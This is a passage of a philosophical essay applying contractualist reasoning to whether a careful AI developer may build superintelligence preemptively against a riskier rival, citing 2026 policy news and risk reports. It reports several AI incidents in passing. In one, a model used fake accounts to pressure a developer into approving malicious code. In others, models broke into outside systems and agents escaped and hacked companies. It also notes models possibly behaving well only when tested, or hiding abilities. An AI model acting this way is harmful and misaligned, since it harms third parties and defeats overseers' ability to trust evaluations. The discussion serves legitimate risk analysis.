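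Even if we set the past aside, the developer has to count any racing it will cause from now on. If the rival would relax once the careful developer held back, the rival's system might carry a 15 per cent risk instead of 20. Building would then be better than pressing for a pause only if the pause had less than about a 38 per cent chance of success. A leading company that gave up a profitable business for fear of killing everyone might also persuade governments and its rivals' employees to take the danger more seriously, which would raise the chance of a pause. But its competitors might instead hire its staff and carry on.

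### Comparing with a world without AI

Critics sometimes object that 10 per cent is an outrageous risk when the alternative is not to build AI at all. The developer can reply that it cannot bring about that alternative, because if premise 1 is true, the rival will build AI even if the developer does not. A person who would prefer a world without AI has a real grievance, but cannot reasonably blame one company for failing to bring that world about.

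This reply is much less useful to a government. A state with authority over both the careful developer and the rival could stop both, so its options include a world in which neither builds. The careful developer might then be justified in building even though the state was wrong to let either of them build.

Supporters of AI can make the same mistake in the other direction. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* discusses a paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Bostrom notes that disease, ageing and other tragedies kill 170,000 people every day, and writes that one could say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He thinks a successful superintelligence could greatly extend the lives of people alive today. Häggström reports that in some of Bostrom's calculations it is best to launch at once even if the chance of disaster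 is 95 per cent.

If the only alternative were never building superintelligence, a person expecting to die in a few decades might have a lot to gain from a very dangerous launch. But a developer that could wait until the system was safer would have to compare launching now with launching later. Bostrom's calculations allow for risk that falls over time, but a company that borrowed only his comparison with surgery could easily overlook the option of delay. Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step.

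All these comparisons take the rival's expected actions as given, even if those actions would be wrong. Someone might hold that one party's expected wrongdoing can never set the baseline for judging what another party does. We would then compare building with what would happen if the rival stopped, as it should. If that left each person with a 2 per cent risk, as a successful pause does, building would raise the risk to 10 per cent. Everyone would then have a complaint of 8 percentage points against building, however certain the rival was to build.

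### How real a pause is in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
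- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not mention a pause, and a developer could accept all four aims and still keep building. The compact might help anyway, because nobody will trust a pause without some way for outsiders to check that the other side has stopped.

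Even this much will be hard to agree on. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a report in Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

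The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US Congress in September, does include a pause. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the United States would have to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

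Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Its chances may improve a little in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, as Parekh notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). But the bill expires when the old Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and President Donald Trump could veto it.

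Trump has shown little interest in a pause. He told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A week later he and the heads of several technology companies signed an accord that includes independent audits but is voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). By early October he had turned down calls for cooperation with China, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Still, Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

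The means to enforce a pause are also missing. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Until those tools exist, a pause might well leave a risk above 2 per cent, because neither side could be sure that the other had stopped.

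On this evidence, it is hard to argue that a joint pause between the United States and China has close to a 56 per cent chance of success in the near future. If the developer could still build later, a 20 per cent chance would be enough to justify waiting, and it is less clear that the chance is below that. Developers also influence the odds. Casar says that some people in the industry have opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A company that lobbied against a pause could not then treat the pause's poor prospects as beyond its control.

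The comparison also depends on where the rival is. If it is another American company, Congress could stop both companies without China's agreement. If it is Chinese, an American pause might stop only the careful developer. But Trump told the UN that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and if he is right, American companies could pause for a while without letting a Chinese rival finish first.

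## Establishing that the risk really falls

If a pause is out of reach and the careful developer can only build or stand aside, its case for building depends on three factual claims. The first is that its system would be safer than the rival's. The second is that building first would stop the rival, slow it down or make it more careful. The third is that the total risk to each person would be lower as a result. It is easy to argue for the first claim and assume that the third follows.

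### How a safer system can add to the risk

In the running example, the rival gives up once the careful developer has built. Suppose instead that it carries on, but learns enough from the careful developer to build a system with a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone instead of 20. Each system is now safer than the one the rival would have built alone, but people have to survive both of them. They have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first and, if they do, an 85 per cent chance of surviving the second. The risk of death is therefore:

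1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 0.235, or 23.5 per cent

If the careful developer had stood aside, everyone's risk of death would have been 20 per cent. Because it built the safer system and improved its rival's, that risk is 3.5 percentage points higher.

Building would lower anyone's risk only if the risk from the rival fell below about 11 per cent or the rival was reasonably likely to stop. If the rival would otherwise carry on at a risk of 15 per cent, the careful developer would need more than a 26 per cent chance of stopping it.

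The calculation assumes that the two systems' risks are independent. If the two companies use similar methods, the risks might be strongly correlated. In the extreme case, the careful developer's system would kill everyone only if the rival's would have done so too. The total risk is then 15 per cent, and building has helped. But a developer that relies on this has to argue both that the systems are similar enough to fail in the same circumstances and that they differ enough for one to be much safer.

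The 10 per cent must also include the risk from everything the careful developer goes on to build. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2 per cent risk of extinction to continue developing AI. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If each release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

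### Is the careful developer's system safer?

Amodei argues that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, two companies could build equally capable systems with very different risks. The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic's own practices make its systems safer.

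Anthropic assesses its own models in regular risk reports. Its August 2026 report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had previously missed. The company deserves credit for reporting this, but even a careful developer can evidently miss a serious fault for most of a year.

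In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the new rating on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

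Their explanation for the low risk matters more to the careful developer than their verdict that it is low. A system too weak to kill everyone is safe whoever builds it. If the risk is low mainly because the system is weak, the verdict provides little evidence about whether Anthropic could make a much more powerful system safer than a rival could.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

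Newer models behaved better. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell they were being tested. If they behaved better because they could tell, the improvement might disappear outside tests.

In four earlier incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. An outside partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and found no other case as serious.

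*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien 2026) describes AI agents that broke loose within OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. On these accounts, OpenAI's lapse looks worse than Anthropic's. But Anthropic reported its own incidents, while the account of OpenAI's comes from critics who want all the companies to stop.

Giving both companies' models the same tests would make the comparison fairer, but only if the tests measured the right danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

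### Does building first stop the rival?

The history of the field gives little reason to think that a careful newcomer makes others stop. As Häggström recounts it, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic and then xAI grew out of distrust of OpenAI. All four are still building, so each newcomer has added a competitor.

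A powerful enough first system might change this, because its owner could use it to stop anyone else from building one. But a developer that planned to do so would have to explain how, and people might have good reason to fear a company with that much power.

Building first might at least slow the rival down. The best evidence on speed concerns Anthropic itself. METR published an assessment in November 2026 after its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses about 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from AI helping with the research.

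This makes it more plausible that Anthropic could finish first, but it doesn't show that a rival would then slow down, and a rival that sees a competitor pulling ahead may well speed up. It also leaves less time for safety work, and Amodei gave the speed of recent progress as his first reason for wanting to slow the whole field.

Anthropic evidently thinks its discoveries could help its competitors. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy may keep a rival from learning how Anthropic does something, but the rival can still see from the finished model that it can be done, and can hire people who know how.

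Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces an exchange on whether the company is restraining the race or driving it. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed things Anthropic had done that looked like racing:

- It made deals for $500 billion of computing power.
- It spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research.
- It dropped its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.
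- It commented that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei replied that much of this was ordinary business, and that Anthropic needed the flexibility it had gained by changing its safety policy. He accepted that the company had made some mistakes, but thought its costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed them. Those decisions included its strong safeguards against biological weapons, its delay in releasing Mythos and its support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety. As in his essays, he argued that leading the field helps a company raise its competitors' standards.

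In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google followed in 2024. This order is some evidence for Amodei's account, though it does not prove that the others were copying Anthropic. SB 53 is better evidence, because it binds Anthropic's competitors whether or not they would choose to follow its example. If Anthropic's support helped to pass the law, the company has made its rivals at least somewhat more open about their risks.

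It is unclear how much safer this has made the other companies. In the calculation above, the rival's risk has to fall from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent before the careful developer can build without making things worse. Nobody has shown that a published policy or a reporting law cuts the risk by close to half. Häggström doubts that the tests in these policies work at all, because a capable model might deliberately hide its abilities, and the company's own staff have to use the model before they can test it. If he is right, the policies that other companies copied may do little to reduce the risk.

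A developer's belief that its rival will never stop can also help make itself true, because the developer will build as fast as it can, and the rival will see that and do the same. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes another pessimistic belief, that doom is inevitable, as false and self-fulfilling, although he also calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "inevitable".

### Staying or leaving

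Some of the people closest to AI development have concluded that the companies should not be doing it, or at least not the way they do now. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September in protest against both Anthropic and OpenAI. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports.

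On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Whether this is good advice depends on how the departures would affect the company. Suppose the careful developer loses its most cautious engineers, which raises the risk from its system from 10 per cent to 16, and it still finishes first. Their departure has then made everyone less safe. But if they were mainly making the company faster and more respectable, leaving might slow it down and strengthen the case for a pause.

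Evan Hubinger puts the extinction risk above 10 per cent but has stayed at Anthropic, whose current models he considers low-risk. He and Coxon both take the danger very seriously. They seem to disagree mainly about whether working at such a company makes the outcome better or worse, and a more accurate estimate of how dangerous AI is would not settle that.

The argument for building is weak for people who are most pessimistic about AI, even if the careful developer is safer. Yudkowsky, for example, co-wrote a book whose subtitle says that superhuman AI "would kill us all". Someone who roughly agreed might put the risk at 90 per cent if the careful developer builds first and 95 per cent if the rival does. Building first would then improve people's chances of survival by at most 5 points, and a slightly better chance of a pause would be worth more.

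Häggström accepts that developers believe what they say about rivals. He thinks "if we don't do it, then someone else will" helps explain the race, along with commercial incentives and the confidence of people who think they can handle it. But he stresses that explaining a behaviour does not excuse it, and compares combining fatalism with profit-seeking to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do worse if each looks after itself than if they cooperate. A developer could answer that refusing to defect does no good if the rival defects anyway, so the argument again depends on whether the rival would.

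### Whose probabilities count

In the running example everyone agrees on the figures, but in practice people disagree. Häggström notes that in 2023 Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. Others think disaster is almost certain, and many people have never considered the risk. If people's prospects justify an act, we need to know whose estimate of those prospects to use.

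Frick uses epistemic probabilities and Steuwer uses objective ones. But nobody can observe the objective chance that an AI system will kill everyone, so on either view a developer has to act on someone's estimate.

The obvious estimate of the risk to use is the developer's own. On this view, what an agent may do depends on what the agent believes. People can act only on what they believe, so a rule that required them to follow a better estimate that they did not have would give them no guidance. And if a developer sincerely believed that it was halving everyone's risk, it seems harsh to say that it wronged them; we might say instead that it got the facts wrong.

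A developer may also know more than its critics. Häggström quotes Amodei's remark that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how hard it is to predict an AI's behaviour from first principles. Häggström replies that if Amodei's laboratory experience has given him good reasons for optimism, he owes it to everyone else to explain them.

Contractualists have a particular reason to side with Häggström here, because they assess principles. Consider a principle that lets developers build whenever they sincerely believe that everyone's risk will fall. It exposes people to every honest mistake, including those that financial incentives encourage, and to the combined effect of many optimistic developers. A stricter principle would let developers build only when they can support that belief with evidence that others can examine. Developers would lose some time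 and have to reveal some secrets. Unless the delay itself puts people in danger, that is a small burden compared with an added risk of death, so a person could reasonably reject the more permissive principle.

Suppose the careful developer believes that its system carries a 10 per cent risk and that the rival will stop. The evidence, however, supports a risk of 18 per cent and an even chance that the rival will carry on and build a system with a 15 per cent risk. The total risk is then about 24 per cent. The developer thinks it is cutting everyone's risk from 20 per cent to 10, but it is raising that risk by about 4 points.

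Its sincerity mostly affects how much we should blame it. A drunk driver who sincerely thinks he is sober is less to blame than one who knows he is drunk. But his sincerity doesn't give pedestrians a reason to accept a rule that lets drivers judge their own sobriety. Police use breath tests because drivers are bad at judging it. A rule based on breath tests also gives the driver usable guidance, since he can take the test before he sets off.

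There are good grounds for worrying that a developer will favour itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere, but notes that his company was winning the race and preparing to go public while he was proposing how to regulate it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic wrote in public and in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it thought a factor above 2 was plausible. Its central estimate was just below 2, so the public statement was not false, but readers could not see how close the estimate was to 2.

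METR (2026) found a different fault in an earlier case, Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic was right, but it had not given others adequate grounds to think so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but this time it thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

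We probably shouldn't use each person's own estimate of the risk instead, even though their lives are at stake and a justification that depends on a figure they think absurd may not seem like a justification to them. Eight billion people will have very different estimates. If each person's own estimate settled the matter, one person with an unfounded terror of computers could make building AI wrong, and someone persuaded that AI was harmless would have no complaint even if the danger was obvious to everyone else. Scanlon's test sets aside individuals' peculiar tastes, so it should presumably set aside their peculiar beliefs too.

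That leaves the probabilities that the shared evidence supports. They fit Frick's version of the test best, because a person can check them and the developer can't improve them by being hopeful. But the most useful evidence may be dangerous to share. Anthropic said that it removed material from METR's assessment to avoid speeding up other developers. If Anthropic was right that publishing such material would speed up a rival, the developer might be unable to prove that everyone's risk was falling without causing it to rise.

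An outside evaluator can partly get round this difficulty by reading the private evidence and reporting a judgement. METR interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and took no payment from the company. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. That check would have helped to show how careful Anthropic really is. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Cotra argues that we can't develop safety standards if we have to rely on opaque judgement, and an evaluator's judgement of secret evidence is still partly opaque to the public.

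Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before they release a system, that the risk is small. The careful developer could reasonably object that this treats standing aside as the safe choice, when standing aside leaves everyone exposed to the risk from its rival. The developer should therefore have to show only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise be. But it holds most of the missing evidence about its own system, and the people at risk hold none. If it could let independent evaluators see that evidence and chooses not to, the people at risk have good reason to discount its estimate.

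## Checking that every person gains

Suppose that a pause is unachievable and building first would cut everyone's risk of death from AI from 20 per cent to 10. Even then, the ex ante Pareto principle supports building only if nobody loses more in other ways than they gain in safety. If even one person would lose more, the developer has to compare complaints, as Frick did in the case of the trapped miner.

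A person's prospects depend on their chance of survival and on how good their life would be if they survived. Let *R* be the value of a person's remaining life if the rival builds and its system kills nobody, and *C* the value if the careful developer builds and its system kills nobody. Building is better for that person only if:

0.9 × *C* > 0.8 × *R*, which means *C* > 0.89 × *R*

So a person can lose up to about 11 per cent of the value of their future and still gain overall, because they are more likely to have a future. Anyone who would lose more is better off with the reckless rival.

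### What superintelligence could be worth to people now alive

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the fullest attempt to calculate what people now alive could gain from the technology. He leaves the loss of future generations for another paper, so his calculation suits the contractualist test. He starts by comparing an immediate launch with never launching.

Let *L* be the number of years a person can expect to live without superintelligence, and *A* the number they can expect if it is aligned, meaning that it does what people intended. If launching carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises the person's life expectancy when:

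(1 − *x*) × *A* > *L*, which means *x* < 1 − *L*/*A*

Bostrom sets *L* at 40 years and *A* at 1,400. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

He gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73. This is slightly too low, because someone who has reached 30 has already survived the dangers of childhood. But using 45 years would lower the break-even risk by less than half a percentage point.

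The 1,400 years come from supposing that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. At a constant death rate of 0.07 per cent a year, a person would live for about 1,400 years on average. Rates of 0.05 and 0.08 per cent would give 2,000 and 1,250 years, and the break-even risk would still be 97 or 98 per cent.

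The result depends much more on whether superintelligence would reverse ageing at all. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

Bostrom has warned against treating 97 per cent as an acceptable level of risk. He says it is only the point at which launching stops raising life expectancy, in a model that ignores many important things. He also writes in the paper that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

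#### Adding the option to wait

His later models allow for delay. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die of other causes before they can benefit. On his formula, waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI falls to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The threshold is about 19 per cent if research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year (*r* is about 0.105), and about 3 per cent if research halves the risk every year. The 97 per cent figure therefore applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching.

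In the model, the best time to launch can still come while the risk is high. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year, it is best to launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. By then, about a fifth of the people alive at the start would have died.

Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. If we discount later years of life by 3 per cent a year, the break-even risk against never launching is about 44 per cent by his formulas. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the break-even risk rises to about 72 per cent.

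In another model, safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system they could release, because they can then study that system directly. The best plan in this model is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. But Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could move the work to less scrupulous developers, which is what the careful developer fears.

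#### Objections to the calculation

Critics object that people care about much more than years of healthy life. Most parents want their children to outlive them, and many people want humanity to continue. Bostrom says an old person might accept a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while a young person might want an earlier one for a parent's sake, and he thinks the two could roughly cancel out. His argument doesn't cover people who would mind the end of humanity even if they and their families had lived long lives.

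Another critic noticed a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In the simple model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is then no worse than certain death for 97 per cent of people and very long lives for the rest. The critic thinks that almost everybody would find the second option abhorrent, and that the first is worse because it probably leaves no one alive. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. An ex ante contractualist who looks only at prospects cannot use the second reply, because each person's prospects are the same under both options if everyone has the same chance of being among the victims.

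The simple model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. A system that obeyed its owners perfectly could give a few people permanent power over everyone else, and some of them might be cruel. Anyone who thinks this likely should value surviving the launch much less.

### Who would be worse off

Bostrom's simple model uses an average person, but the Pareto principle requires every person to gain. He accepts that the best time to launch differs from person to person. Old, ill or poor people have less to lose and often less time to wait, while young and comfortable people can wait longer for a safer system.

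The table applies his figure of 1,400 years to five people. The third column gives the highest risk from the careful developer's system that would be worth taking if the alternative were no superintelligence. The last two columns give expected years of life in the running example, where somebody will build superintelligence.

| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk | Expected years if the rival builds | Expected years if the careful developer builds |
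|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 1 | 99.9% | 1,120 | 1,260 |
| Elderly | 10 | 99.3% | 1,120 | 1,260 |
| Young and healthy | 60 | 95.7% | 1,120 | 1,260 |
| No access to the benefits from either system | 40 | 0% | 32 | 36 |
| Access only if the rival wins | 40 | 0% | 1,120 | 36 |

The fourth person gets only danger from superintelligence, so any risk is too high for them compared with a world without it. But if somebody is going to build it anyway, this person still gains four years if the careful developer does it. Critics who say that AI will benefit only the rich may be right, and may have a strong case against AI in general, but this doesn't show that preemptive building makes the poor worse off.

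The break-even risks would be different for someone who thinks a life is complete at about 70. A young person with that view has little to gain from the extra centuries and could lose decades. Bostrom rejects the view, arguing that long life seems unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is decent evidence that old people value staying alive, but we can learn little from it about how much anyone would value an eleventh century of life.

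#### People who cannot wait

In the table, building first is equally good for the ill and the healthy because both systems deliver their benefits at the same time. But a careful developer might well test for longer before releasing anything, and some people would die during the extra wait.

The developer's greater safety raises each person's chance of surviving the launch from 80 to 90 per cent. An extra wait cancels this gain if the person has more than about an 11 per cent chance of dying before it ends. With a constant yearly death rate, as in Bostrom's model, that happens after roughly 12 per cent of the person's remaining life expectancy:

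- Someone with one year left could afford to wait about six weeks.
- Someone with ten years left could afford about 14 months.
- Someone with 60 years left could afford about seven years.

If the careful developer tested its system for two years and the rival would have released cures at once, the careful developer's building first would make the gravely ill and the elderly worse off, though the young would still gain. But the rival's cures would also take time to reach patients. Bostrom expects new treatments from systems just short of superintelligence to need long clinical trials before they save many lives. If the rival's cures needed them too, someone with a year to live might have little hope under either developer, and so would lose little if the careful one built first.

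#### People on the losing side

Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but he does not examine this in his paper. A developer that appeals to the Pareto principle has to examine it.

Suppose a citizen of the rival's country would lose political freedom, income or security if a foreign company controlled the most powerful technology in the world. This person's life would have a value of 100 if the rival succeeded and 80 if the careful developer did. The citizen's prospects are then 0.8 × 100 = 80 if the rival builds and 0.9 × 80 = 72 if the careful developer does, so the citizen has a complaint of 8 against the careful developer building.

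We therefore have to compare complaints. Someone whose life would be worth 100 either way has prospects worth 80 if the developer holds back and 90 if it builds, and so has a complaint of 10 against holding back. This is stronger than the citizen's complaint of 8 against building, so the developer may still build. But if the citizen would lose more than about 22 per cent of the value of their future, their complaint is the stronger one, and on the ex ante view the developer must hold back, however few such citizens there are.

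Not every loss of this kind would count equally. A dictator might lose a great deal if their country failed to get superintelligence first, but wanting to keep dominating other people is hardly a reasonable ground for rejecting a principle. An ordinary citizen's fear of foreign domination does seem to be a reasonable ground.

This is awkward for developers who, like Amodei, warn against leaving AI to authoritarian powers. If control of the technology could change people's lives that much, it is harder to claim that nobody in a rival country would lose anything important if an American company controls it first. Many people under an authoritarian government might gain from its defeat, but some probably would not.

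If a developer made a binding commitment to share medical and economic benefits with people in the rival's country, most of them might gain on balance. They would have to find the commitment credible despite having no power to enforce it, and it would have to hold even if the developer's own government tried to control the system.

### People who dislike gambling

The calculations so far use expected years, so a 50 per cent chance of 80 years counts the same as a certain 40. But Bostrom observes that hardly anyone would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

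One explanation is that extra years matter less to a person who already has many. Bostrom allows for this with a formula based on health research. Under the middle version, a person would need about a 60 per cent chance of winning to accept the bet on doubling their life. That version lowers the break-even risk in his simple model only from 97 to 93 per cent.

A person might also give extra weight to the worst outcome, whatever value they put on each year. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice permits this. In one simple version, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome, so a 50 per cent chance counts as only 25 per cent. This person would launch superintelligence only if the risk was below 83 per cent. If superintelligence added just 20 years of life, they would accept a risk of up to 18 per cent, while someone who went by expected years would accept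 up to 33 per cent.

If rational people can differ in this way, it is unclear whose attitude we should use when a choice affects them all. Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) lists three possibilities: we may use any reasonable attitude, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the people we are choosing for. Buchak favours caution, saying in a passage quoted in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we cannot choose a seriously risky gamble for someone "unless we have some reason to think that he would take that gamble himself". Andreas Mogensen points out that this reasoning is closer to Scanlon's contractualism than to utilitarianism.

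Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues that ex ante contractualism ignores differences in people's risk preferences, so some people could reasonably reject the level of risk it allows. She proposes calculating the population's average risk preference and permitting only risks below that level. This would rule out some gambles that improve everyone's expected benefit. But people who are more cautious than average could still face risks they would never choose, and it is hard to see why an average should satisfy them when contractualism requires a justification to each person.

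Deferring to each person's own attitude to risk creates a different problem. Suppose we must give one person a certain benefit of 50 and another a coin flip between 100 and nothing. A cautious person wants the certain benefit and a gambler wants the coin flip, so we can please both. Now suppose the certain benefit would be 51 if we swapped them. Both would dislike the swap. But however the coin landed, the only change in the pattern of benefits would be that someone got 51 instead of someone getting 50. We must therefore choose either the option both people dislike or the one that is sure to turn out slightly worse overall.

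The philosopher Simon Blessenohl identified this kind of dilemma. Cibinel (2022), in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, proposes a way out based on the complaints that people with different attitudes to risk could make. If the dilemma is real, showing that an option is better for everyone by their own standards does not quite settle that we should choose it.

Preemptive building largely avoids these disputes when its only effect is to lower the chance of the same harm. A cautious person who squares probabilities counts a 90 per cent chance of survival as 81 per cent and an 80 per cent chance as 64 per cent. A gambler would weight the chances differently, but anyone who prefers living to dying should prefer the better odds. The person can't refuse to gamble, because they face a risk whatever the developer does.

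Caution can strengthen the developer's case. Someone who maximises expected value would accept a loss of up to 11 per cent in the quality of their future in return for the lower risk, while a cautious person who squares probabilities would accept up to 21 per cent. So a very cautious citizen of the rival's country might prefer the careful developer to win where a less cautious neighbour would not. Caution weakens the case when the alternative is no superintelligence at all, because a cautious person then has a safe option to keep.

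### People who do not exist yet

If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so a developer might say that future people gain the most from its caution. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that each future person usually has only a very weak claim to our help.

In Curran's example, a philanthropist, Arthur, can fund either treatment that will save ten dying patients or AI safety research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. It would save 50 lives in expectation, but improve each person's chance of survival by only one in two million. If we cannot add claims together, each patient's claim is overwhelmingly stronger than that of anyone the research would help. She thinks most attempts to help people in the far future are like Arthur's research, because we can rarely change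 each person's prospects by more than a tiny amount.

Curran's argument from tiny probabilities doesn't apply to the running example, because building there lowers the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. But *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* also sets aside some problems that are harder to avoid here. It assumes that the number of future people stays the same whatever we do, and that they can complain about their welfare just as we can. Extinction would change the number of future people more than anything else could, and the people it prevented from existing would never be there to complain.

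It is also hard to say how a particular future person would benefit. Whoever controls superintelligence will affect where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. Someone born in 2150 after the careful developer succeeds would probably never have been born if the rival had succeeded instead. We can say that building the AI improved that person's prospects only if we can compare living with never existing. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and contractualists have no agreed solution to it.

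The Pareto principle is therefore easiest to apply to people who are alive when the developer chooses. Future people are unlikely to be counterexamples to the developer's claim that everyone gains, but the developer cannot easily cite them as support for it either.

### Whether anything is good for everyone

Barbara Fried objects in *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* that the ex ante view works only in a few stylised cases, which raises the question of whether preemptive building in the real world could be one of them. Vallentyne writes in *Facing Up to Scarcity*, a review of Fried's 2020 book, that one of Fried's main targets is the moral weight philosophers give to highly simplified thought experiments.

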